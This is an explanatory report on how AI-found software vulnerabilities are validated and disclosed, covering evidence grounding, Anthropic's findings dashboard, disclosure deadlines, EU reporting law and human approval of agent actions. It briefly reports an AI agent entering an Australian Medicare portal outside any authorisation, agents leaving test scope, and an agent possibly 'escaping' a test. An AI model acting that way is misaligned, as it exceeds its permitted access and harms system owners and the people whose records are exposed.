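Judging seriousness is harder to automate because it depends on what the data means to people. An appointment at an HIV clinic can reveal a diagnosis, but a program might score the appointments flaw as a minor leak because it exposes only a date, a time and a department name. Anthropic's dashboard allows for such disagreement by recording up to three severity ratings for each finding, from the model, the outside reviewer and the maintainer.

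A finding can fall outside the test in two ways. The agent may have stayed within the scope and found a flaw in another company's product, in which case the tester should record the flaw and arrange to tell that company. Or the agent may have left the scope to find the flaw, which the Alliance treats as out-of-scope activity however valuable the finding is.

### What the 94.2% counts

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a *candidate* as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be valid.

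The firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Their count of valid findings includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the faulty code rarely runs or the product was never meant to withstand that kind of attack. The 94.2% therefore measures how often the bug existed, and is a much weaker guide to how often it was new or worth fixing. Anthropic warns that the firms can also be wrong, and considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure.

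The same rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic's programme gives priority to findings of critical and high severity. If the firms had picked the 6,376 they reviewed at random, the rate would be accurate for the rest to within about 0.6 percentage points. The true rate for the rest could be lower if the models' most serious claims have the best evidence, or higher if their serious claims are exaggerated and their minor ones accurate. There would be about 29,800 more real bugs at the same rate, but about 15,800 if only half of the remaining candidates were real, and the dashboard doesn't provide enough information to choose between the two figures. Reviewing 400 of the remaining candidates, picked at random, would give their rate to within about five percentage points.

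Reviewing all of them would take far longer. Anthropic does not publish the time spent on each finding, so any estimate needs an assumption. Four hours is a plausible average for reproducing a bug, rating it and writing it up:

```
31,590 candidates × 4 hours = 126,360 hours
126,360 hours ÷ 1,600 working hours a year ≈ 79 years of one person's work
```

At one hour each, the total falls to about 20 years, and at eight hours it rises to about 158. The firms reviewed 6,376 findings in at most a year, since Anthropic's count starts with findings from November 2025. At that pace, they would need up to five years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing more. Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step" in its programme.

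### A receipt from outside the model

Much of that time goes into finding out whether a claim has anything behind it. Evidence grounding, the first of the five properties that dos Santos proposes for a harness, is meant to remove unsupported claims before a person sees them. A finding *f* may contain several claims, and each claim *c* has to satisfy this condition:

```
cite(c) ≠ ∅  ∧  supports(c, cite(c)) ≠ Rejected
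```

Here cite(c) is the set of *receipts* for the claim, and ≠ ∅ means there must be at least one. A receipt is a piece of raw output, such as the server's response, stored with its time, its target, a hash and a reference to the action that produced it. The function "supports" is a check that runs outside the model and returns Confirmed, Rejected or NeedsReview. The harness may keep a claim marked NeedsReview, but it must label it and not present it as fact.

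For the appointments flaw, the evidence would be the two login sessions and the response containing the second patient's appointment. A fluent explanation of why the flaw probably exists would not count. Dos Santos suggests testing a harness by giving it a convincing but invented transcript that matches no recorded action, and checking whether it accepts the finding.

Dos Santos's tool, NeuroSploit, has 27 of these checks, each written for particular kinds of weakness. They would help least with an unfamiliar kind of flaw, which a person would probably have to judge. Dos Santos has not yet measured how many false findings the checks let through or how many real ones they reject.

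Many tools ask a second model whether the first one is right, but under dos Santos's framework, "model agreement is not evidence". Suppose three models each accept one false finding in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only one false finding in a thousand. If they all made the same mistakes, they would accept one in ten, and the two extra models would add nothing. Models that learned from similar text and read the same misleading summary are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

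The Cloud Security Alliance takes the same position, but it counts a second model's check as an observation when the model resends the request to the server and reads the real response. Rereading the first model's account and confirming it is only quality control on the report. If an auditor will rely heavily on the result, even a repeated request is not enough, and the evidence must come through a channel that the agent does not control alone, such as a separate recording of network traffic.

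Repeating the request is not always sensible. If the flaw crashes the appointments server, the hospital will not want testers to trigger it again. In such cases, the Alliance accepts a preserved record of the first attempt if it came through an independent channel and testers can account for everyone who has handled it since. The report must then say that nobody reproduced the flaw.

### When the target's replies are false

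A receipt shows what the agent's tools received, which may differ from what the server did. Some defenders deliberately send attackers false information. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects an agent's checking.

The experiment used a practice web shop with deliberate flaws and placed a program between the shop and the agent. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each did 15 pairs of trials per flaw on three flaws, making 225 pairs in all. The shop carried out every request normally, but in one trial of each pair the program changed certain replies before the agent saw them. The flaws remained, and each could still be proved in another way.

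An agent succeeded only if it obtained the evidence, reported the flaw, and had a record of its actions that supported the report.

| Flaw | What the altered reply showed | Success with true replies | Success with altered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A failed login or an empty search, every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| Reading another customer's basket | The agent's own basket, empty, the first two times | 45.3% | 40.0% |
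| A password hash (a scrambled password) inside a login token | A token without the hash, once | 84.0% | 58.7% |

The agents kept trying to prove the SQL injection. After the first altered reply, the median agent took 14 more actions than in the paired trial, nine of them repeats. In 19 of the 75 altered trials, the agent tried a different form of attack or another kind of check, but none of these obtained the proof. Chen and colleagues doubled the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs, and the agents still failed to establish the flaw. A tester who judged thoroughness by the number of actions would have overrated these runs.

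The losses in the other two tasks were smaller, probably because the false replies stopped after one or two attempts, so an agent that tried again could get a true answer. With the login token, 44 of the 45 agents that obtained the evidence wrote a supported report, so finding the evidence was the main difficulty.

These errors are missed flaws, and evidence grounding does little to prevent them. It can stop an agent from reporting a flaw without proof, but it cannot supply proof the agent never received. The danger for the hospital is a clean report on a program that is still open to attack.

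The SQL injection task was a hard test. The program altered every obvious proof that the attack had worked, and the agents had at most 40 tool calls to find another way to confirm it. Even when the program's replies were true, they succeeded less than half the time. The models were also older than GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so the study does not show that a person would have noticed the deception. An independent monitor on the server would have shown that the attack had worked, whether a person or an agent was running the test.

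Chen and colleagues scored the trials using ordinary code to establish what evidence each agent had obtained and two AI judges to read its report. The judges agreed on 416 of the 450 reports, and another AI judge decided the remaining 34. A human security expert then audited all 450.

### A flaw in the mathematics

The flaws described so far have been mistakes in particular programs, which their maintainers can correct. In July 2026, Anthropic announced the discovery of a weakness in the design of HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a NIST competition to choose new standards. Every program that implemented HAWK correctly would have had the weakness, and correcting the code would not have removed it.

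HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, and Claude Mythos Preview found one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that several copies of the model read the published research, worked on the mathematics and ran experiments. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable, but a second pursued it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed on an attack. The model then wrote software to check the attack from start to finish.

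The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. They mostly managed the project, for example by suggesting how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break. Restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published.

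The attack was fairly easy to check because anyone can create a fresh key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic also announced an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, but nobody can test the attack by running it, because it would require encrypting 2^105 chosen messages, far more than any computer could process. People had to check the reasoning instead. The model devised the attack in a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

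They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker. Even so, the comparison suggests that how long people need to validate a discovery depends less on how hard it was to make than on whether someone can run it. Most software flaws, like the HAWK attack, can be run. For results like the one on AES, a proof that a computer can check could replace some of the human work, but someone would still have to confirm that it proves the statement that matters.

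### Whose sign-off auditors accept

If the hospital's pharmacy takes card payments, the hospital has to follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. A tester's findings may then become evidence for an outside assessor who judges whether the hospital complies.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester may be an employee or an outsider, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. The Council suggests certifications and past experience as signs of competence. After the organisation corrects a flaw, someone must repeat the test to confirm the fix.

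The standard's detailed requirements call for a qualified tester but do not specify how much of the work that tester must do by hand. A hospital could reasonably argue that a qualified person who directs an agent and checks its findings meets them. Outside the detailed requirements, the guidance describes penetration testing as "a highly manual process", and the statement of the requirement's objective refers to "a competent manual attacker". Both phrases suggest that a test by an agent alone would not be enough. The hospital would be wise to ask the assessor before the test, because the assessor will decide whether it meets the standard.

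The PCI Security Standards Council is stricter about the assessors themselves. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to sort evidence and draft text, but not to decide whether an organisation complies or authorise the release of findings. If the hospital uses its own AI tool to monitor compliance, the assessor may not rely on that tool's evaluation of the evidence and must take independent samples and interview staff. The lead assessor and the assessment firm remain responsible for any errors, because AI is a tool and "cannot be held responsible".

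The Council also warns that AI can misunderstand complicated findings or miss details. That was easier to argue when the Council published the guidelines in March 2025 than it is now, but the rule on responsibility does not depend on this warning.

The Cloud Security Alliance's assurance standard is more open to tests with no human involvement, which can in principle earn its highest grade for evidence. But the evaluator who confirms the findings must be independent of the company that sells the agent, and a human auditor, assessor or reviewer appointed by the customer must decide whether to rely on them. If the agent's evidence is to replace part of a conventional test, the claim must also state who is accountable for its accuracy and what the customer can do if it proves wrong. An auditor does not have to accept a result even if it is certified.

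Both sets of rules therefore require sign-off from an independent, accountable person, but neither requires that person to reproduce each flaw by hand.

### How much of the review software can take over

Sims, who trains penetration testers, argues that humans must keep validating findings. He would treat everything an AI tool produces as a lead until a tester can say what the attacker controls, which security boundary the attack crosses, how to repeat it and what harm it can be shown to do. He says AI-written reports often assign a score of 9.8 out of 10 to something that may not be a flaw, and he fears that testers who rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves will lose the skill to check its output.

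Sims's standard of proof is sound, but that doesn't mean a person has to apply it. Software can repeat an attack and record what happened. Sims relies on experience rather than measurements, and his article also promotes his course. The outside firms' results count against his view, at least for the findings they chose to review, about 19 in 20 of which described a real bug. The HAWK attack came with a working check that the model wrote itself.

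How far a hospital or maintainer can trust automatic validation also depends on the quality of what goes into it. Let *q* be the share of candidates that are real, *s* the share of real ones that the software accepts, and *e* the share of false ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of accepted findings that are real is then:

```
P(real, given accepted) = s × q / ( s × q + e × (1 − q) )
```

Suppose, for illustration, that software accepts 95% of real findings and 5% of false ones. If 94% of the candidates are real, 99.7% of the accepted findings will be real. If only 20% of the candidates are real, that share drops to about 83%, so roughly one accepted finding in six is false. The same software could therefore work very well on the candidates the firms have reviewed and noticeably worse on the 31,590 they have not.

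People could check every finding that the software rates as critical and a random sample of the rest, instead of reviewing every candidate. The sample would include some candidates the software rejected, because otherwise nobody would notice real flaws that it wrongly rejected. If the sample showed too many errors for one kind of flaw, people could go back to reviewing every candidate of that kind. This would save most of the hours estimated above while leaving a person responsible for the standard the software applies.

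At the hospital, the agent could reproduce the appointments flaw, search the public records and draft the report within minutes. The tester would then check the saved responses and confirm with the hospital's contact that the live system uses the same settings. The two would also have to agree on how severe the flaw is, since the contact knows which clinics use the program and what an appointment there would reveal.

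## Deciding whom to tell about a flaw, and when

The tester and the hospital's contact now agree that the appointments flaw is real and serious. But another company makes the program, other clinics use it, and the hospital cannot repair it, so somebody has to tell the maker. Until a fix is ready, each additional person who hears about the flaw could misuse it or tell others.

### From private report to publication

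Coordinated disclosure usually takes six steps:

1. The finder looks for a private channel, such as the vendor's security email address. A public bug tracker would tell attackers at the same moment as the maintainer.
2. The finder sends a report that explains the possible damage, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw.
3. The maintainer replies, reproduces the flaw and forms a view of its severity.
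4. The maintainer writes a fix while both sides keep quiet. This period of secrecy is the *embargo*.
5. The maintainer releases the fix, or *patch*, with a short public notice. The notice often carries a CVE number, an entry in a shared catalogue that lets everyone refer to the flaw by the same name.
6. The finder publishes the full technical details, often after giving users time to install the patch.

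If the maintainer never replies, the finder can ask an outside coordinator, such as a national computer emergency response team (CERT), to make contact. If the maintainer replies but does nothing, the finder needs a deadline.

The deadline is a compromise in an old dispute. Happe and colleagues describe one side as favouring *full disclosure*, which means publishing a flaw at once so that defenders have to act. Vendors and CERTs preferred private warnings. Both sides had a point, because publication informs defenders and attackers at the same time. The hospital could switch off online booking the day the flaw was published, but a thief could also start reading appointments that day.

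AI has made long embargoes riskier. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found both. If two friendly teams can find the same flaw within a short time, a hostile team can too. Suppose the chance of that is 1% a day. The chance would then be about 26% over a 30-day embargo and about 60% over 90 days.

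That is an argument for faster fixes, which a shorter deadline can only encourage. If the vendor needs 50 days regardless of the deadline, publishing the flaw after 30 days gives attackers 20 days to exploit it before there is a patch.

### A flaw found during a client's test

The hospital paid for the test, and a testing contract normally gives the client the report and forbids the tester from sharing its contents. Nobody owns the fact that a product has a flaw, but the contract can still bar the tester from disclosing it.

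The hospital may want to keep a flaw in its booking program secret, since news of it could attract attackers. The other clinics that use the program would want its maker to know immediately. If the contract doesn't cover disclosure to the maker, a tester may breach it by reporting the flaw, but saying nothing would leave forty clinics exposed.

The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a clause before the test. Under the clause, the tester tells the hospital first, because the hospital can restrict the program while it waits for a fix. After a few days the tester may report the flaw to the maker, leaving out the hospital's name, its addresses and any patient data. The hospital could also report the flaw itself, since makers tend to listen to paying customers, though it would still need the tester to answer technical questions.

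The AI company whose model found the flaw may also restrict whom the tester can tell. When Anthropic gave about 50 large organisations access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, it initially required them to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer objected, writing that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic said the participants had asked for the confidentiality, and changed the agreements to allow responsible sharing. A testing firm should read its model provider's terms before promising a client that it can warn others about a flaw.

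### What the three companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published rules for disclosing flaws they find themselves. The rules do not bind a testing firm that rents their models, but they are the obvious ones for it to copy.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the timetable that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports made before then keep the old 90-day deadline. As a result, a report of a high-severity flaw sent on 31 December is due for publication on 31 March, while one sent the next day is due two months earlier, on 31 January.

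OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadlines. OpenAI published the first version that June, and its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explained that AI would find more complicated bugs, which might take longer to fix properly. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the current text, which dates from September 2025, but it has added a five-stage plan drawn from the PHP work. Under this plan, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

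The Google policy belongs to Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days. Since 2021 it had allowed vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users a further 30 to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November. Project Zero now publishes a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has a fix. The team's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls this "Full X", where X is the number of days.

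| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review before sending | Generally, by a security researcher | Always, by a security engineer | No explicit rule |
| Deadline | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | None | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if the vendor is making progress; longer for unusually hard fixes | Not needed | Only in rare cases, five in 12 years |
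| Active exploitation | 7 days, and perhaps 7 more | May publish without consent | 7 days |
| Silent maintainer | Outside coordinator after 30 days (15 from January), then publication at the deadline | May publish or tell an authority | Publication at the deadline |
| Full technical details | Usually 45 days after the patch (30 from January) | Usually when the vendor agrees | At the deadline |

Anthropic's text is less clear than the table. Anthropic promises to share details at the deadline or when a patch comes out, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere says it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. The two statements are consistent if the first publication is a short notice. Garrity complained about the same mismatch in the earlier version in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and Anthropic kept it in the new one.

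Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, also noticed that Anthropic was not keeping to its 90-day deadline. About three weeks after Anthropic opened its public dashboard in May, ten findings were past the deadline and still secret, and another 168 would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious reports were overdue, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extension was kind to the maintainers, but vendors learn not to plan around a deadline when the finder quietly lets it pass.

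### The same flaw under each timetable

Suppose the finder reports the appointments flaw, rated high, on 1 March 2027. By then Anthropic's new deadlines are in force and Project Zero allows 60 days. The table shows when the full details would normally come out.

| What happens after the report | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor patches on 21 March | About 20 April | When the vendor agrees | 30 April |
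| The vendor asks for more time and patches on 10 April | About 10 May | When the vendor agrees | 30 April |
| The vendor never replies | 31 March, after a coordinator has tried from 16 March | No set date | 30 April |
| Evidence of attacks appears on 11 March, and the seven days start then | 18 March, or 25 March with an extension | No set date | 18 March |

Under Anthropic's policy, users get about a month to install the patch in the first two cases. Under Project Zero's, they get 40 days if the vendor is quick and 20 if it is slow, so a vendor can give its customers more time only by working faster. That is a sensible incentive, but it puts a slow vendor's customers at a disadvantage.

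Silvanovich argues that attackers lose little when the details of a patched flaw are withheld, because they can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. She treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model. The Firefox experiment by Ament, Edelman and colleagues, in which an open-weight model turned security fixes into working exploits, supports her. The comparison is easier with Firefox because its code is public. But models can also translate finished programs back into readable code, as Happe and colleagues point out, so closed-source vendors should not expect much protection. Withholding details for a month probably still stops attackers who are unwilling to do this work or can't afford it, but it also prevents defenders from checking whether anyone has used the flaw against them.

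The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised three objections to cutting its deadline immediately. The cut would expose flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors would rush to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones reported by people who set no deadline. And some vendors would conclude that they could never meet the target and stop trying. Project Zero therefore cut its deadline in stages. Anthropic is cutting its deadline for serious flaws by two thirds in a single step, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing a technical standard.

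The PHP flaws are a useful test of the shorter limits. OpenAI says the coalition handling them worked for two months while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections. Under Anthropic's new timetable, the ordinary deadline with its extension would have expired after 44 days, so the maintainers would have needed one of the exceptions, or the details might have come out before the protections were ready. But two months of secrecy was also risky, as Wiz's independent discovery shows, and it succeeded because the other finder was friendly.

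OpenAI's flexibility suited maintainers who were working hard on a fix. It would work less well with a vendor that does nothing, because OpenAI may publish but doesn't have to. For a testing firm with ordinary clients, a disclosure deadline with a written rule for extensions is probably better, because nobody then has to decide in the middle of a dispute how long to wait.

### When the law sets the deadline

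Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the European Union have had to follow the reporting rules of the Cyber Resilience Act, so they can no longer choose freely whom to tell about a flaw. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, they must have a working disclosure policy and a way to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours.

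Under the Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products already on sale.

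The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The hospital's tester had permission, so the successful test does not start the maker's 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities. Evidence of an earlier intruder in the same server's logs would start it. If a tester sends the maker such evidence on a Friday evening, the maker has until Saturday evening to give the warning, so the tester has good reason to telephone as well. It is less clear whether an AI agent that escaped from a test is a malicious actor.

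The Act places the reporting duty on manufacturers, not on the tester, the hospital or a volunteer who gives software away outside any business. But other laws may apply. EU data protection rules normally give an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. If the agent had copied patient records from the outside laboratory, the 72 hours would start when the laboratory found out. China requires companies that sell network products there to report flaws to a ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so a private report to an international vendor may reach the Chinese government the same week.

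Security experts objected to the draft European rules because governments would end up holding lists of unpatched flaws, which would attract spies and thieves. The final version lets the team that receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases. It still takes the first decision away from the vendor, which is easier to defend for flaws that criminals are already using, because keeping those flaws secret mainly helps the criminals.

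### Three months before Australia heard

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to the news outlet Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

A maker needs time to patch a new flaw before the public hears about it, but the owner of a system that somebody has already entered needs to know at once, so that it can check its logs, change its passwords and work out whose records the intruder saw. Even if OpenAI was still unsure what its agent had done, it could have warned the portal's owner and filled in the details later.

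The case also exposes a gap in all three disclosure policies. Their deadlines start on the day of the report, so they limit how long the recipient may take but set no firm limit on how long the finder may wait before reporting. Anthropic's stated aim of notifying vendors as soon as possible is good, but it sets no deadline.

Anthropic's dashboard at least makes the wait easier to see. It lists a hash for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but outsiders can later check the published details against it. Once Anthropic reports a flaw, the entry also shows when the model found it. The dates come from the company's own records, so the list is weaker evidence than one kept by somebody else.

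### What happened at curl

An AI company can send a thousand reports in an afternoon, and a volunteer may have to read them after work. This problem became famous through curl, a free program for moving data across the internet that runs in billions of phones, cars and computers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, started a bug bounty in 2019.

By early 2024 Stenberg was complaining about reports that people had clearly written with chatbots. The reports were polite and well organised but wrong, and some described code that did not exist. When he asked a question, the sender pasted it into the chatbot and returned another page of confident nonsense. In May 2025 he began asking every reporter whether they had used AI, and threatened to ban anyone who sent what he called slop.

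In July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about one in five of the security reports the project had received that year looked like AI slop, and only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members half an hour or more, and sometimes three hours. Even at the low end of those figures, the team spent about 30 person-hours on reports for each real vulnerability.

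Two months later the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems he had found with AI tools. The project made about 50 fixes based on the list, mostly for ordinary bugs, and Stenberg publicly praised the work. Rogers understood the code well enough to choose what was worth sending, while many of the bounty hunters apparently did not read their own reports.

The slop reports kept coming, and in January 2026 Stenberg announced that the bounty would close at the end of the month. He wanted to remove the incentive to send worthless reports. In one 16-hour stretch that January, the project had received seven reports, none of which described a vulnerability. Closing the bounty was still a real loss, because it had paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019.

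By April, he said, the slop had mostly given way to a large number of ordinary security reports, many of them very good, which were taking up hours of his day. The models had improved and the bounty had ended within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change.

Other maintainers noticed the same change. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the encryption software used by much of the web. Arapov says early AI reports were "appalling", but those that OpenSSL later received from Anthropic, including raw model output, were as good as reports written by people and sometimes better. He particularly likes a report with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify it right away.

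False reports also harm people who did not send them. A team that has just spent an evening on a false report will have less patience with the next one from a stranger, so a real flaw may wait a week. Teams first read reports from known senders with a good record. A testing firm should therefore care about the quality of every report it sends, even when nobody pays for accuracy, and it would be foolish to let an agent send its first hundred reports under the firm's name without checking them.

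### Pace, labels, fixes and severity

Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones because somebody has to write the fix. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's policy is to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports, except for flaws that attackers are already using.

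Pacing reports helps the maintainer, but the flaws not yet reported remain just as dangerous. If Anthropic has 100 findings for one project and agrees to send five a week, the last batch goes out 19 weeks after the first, and its 30-day deadline starts only then. Shortening the deadline can therefore have little effect on the total delay for the projects with the most flaws.

Having more people work on reported flaws would help more than shortening the disclosure deadline. In June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects with a single disclosure process. It is too new to have much of a record.

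Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI discovery and, when it can, attaches a suggested patch labelled with its origin. Projects can use the first label to send AI reports through their own checks without guessing from the prose style which reports those are. A suggested patch saves time if it is right, but it may fix only the example in the report and leave the underlying mistake, or break something else. The maintainer therefore still has to understand the flaw before accepting the code.

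Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer on a flaw's severity. This is sensible, because maintainers know how people use their software and, as Garrity notes, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. However, the new timetable gives maintainers a small incentive to dispute ratings, because they gain 15 days if a flaw is downgraded from high to medium.

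Project Zero avoids that argument by ignoring severity when it sets the publication date. Silvanovich's reason is that severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not whether attackers find it. That is true of discovery, but publication tells attackers about every flaw equally, and publishing an unfixed flaw does more harm if the flaw is severe. The stronger reason for the rule is that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. It has also stopped making publication depend on whether a bug counts as fixed. Ordinary software can therefore calculate the date, and people decide only the rare exceptions, where their judgement is worth the time.

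### What a reviewer adds before the report goes out

Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had checked and sent 1,862 of them. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers without that check, and warns that they may include false positives.

This seems inconsistent with the policy, which says that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. Anthropic's own staff may have looked at some of the 3,225. Some maintainers had also asked for unreviewed findings. Garrity counted 1,129 such requests among the 1,596 findings reported by late May, but the November dashboard does not show how many of the later findings maintainers had asked for.

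Anthropic has stricter rules for the reports it receives than for those it sends. It requires people who submit reports to its bug bounty to validate every finding and include a working proof of concept, and it may close theoretical reports written by AI.

Few of the reported flaws have patches yet:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
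| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic's totals grew by about 21 reports a day and about three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the bugs already reported, even if no new reports arrived. The estimate is pessimistic, since patches lag behind reports, projects may fix bugs without telling Anthropic, some reports will be duplicates or not worth fixing, and Anthropic has revised some of its counts. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 findings, so most of the reports had at least reached somebody.

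Slow human review explains only part of the delay. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because of limited capacity. Faster review would lengthen that queue and then the maintainers' queue.

The best evidence on sending reports without review comes from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. Projects that sign up receive the model's reports directly. Penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but already known, and one was invalid.

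Reviewing those 97 reports would have spared maintainers 12 of them. If each check took four hours, the review would have taken 388 hours, or about 32 for each report avoided. A maintainer can probably dismiss a duplicate in much less time, so for findings like these, human review seems to take more time than it saves. But the sample is small: with one invalid report in 97, the true rate of invalid reports could be nearly 6%. A weaker model or a careless operator could produce a far higher rate, as curl's maintainers found.

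The comparison also treats all hours as equal. A company pays for its reviewers' time, but a volunteer who loses an hour to a duplicate report gives up their own free time and may not be willing to give any more, so consent matters more than the error rate. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suited to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Such a project can reasonably decide to accept a few duplicates in exchange for speed, and it can pause the reports or leave, but a lone maintainer who never signed up hasn't made that choice.

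Whether a disclosure deadline applies also depends on review. An unreviewed finding from OSS Scanner does not start a compulsory countdown, but if Anthropic later validates it, the countdown may begin when the maintainers hear about the validation. The reviewer's role goes beyond catching errors, because someone at the company has to be willing to say that the flaw exists and answer questions about it before the company threatens to publish it in 30 days.

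For the appointments program, the tester has already confirmed the flaw with the hospital, so a second full review would add little. A colleague could spend ten minutes checking that the report names the right version, contains no patient data and goes to the right address. The sender should also be someone who will still be available when the maker replies.

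## How well human approval works in practice

A tester who approves an agent's actions often has only a few seconds to judge a line of code, with a dozen more requests waiting. Disclosure reports can get closer scrutiny, because a colleague who spends ten minutes on one can read all of it, question the tester and hold the report back.

### What an approver needs

An approval is meaningful only if the person giving it understands what the action will do, has time to think about it and has the authority to refuse. The request must also arrive before the action takes effect.

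The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes what happens when a condition for effective oversight is missing. In Poland, an algorithm decided how much help job seekers would get. Advisers were formally allowed to overrule it, but they had too much work, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had the power to stop wrong debt notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review. EDPS therefore adds that the person must want to prevent harm.

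People who approve an agent's actions often don't understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let every action through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that script. Similarly, a tester who sees only the command that launches an exploit can't tell what it will do to the appointments server.

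### Following the machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The best test of it in security work is a randomised trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent used in the trial.

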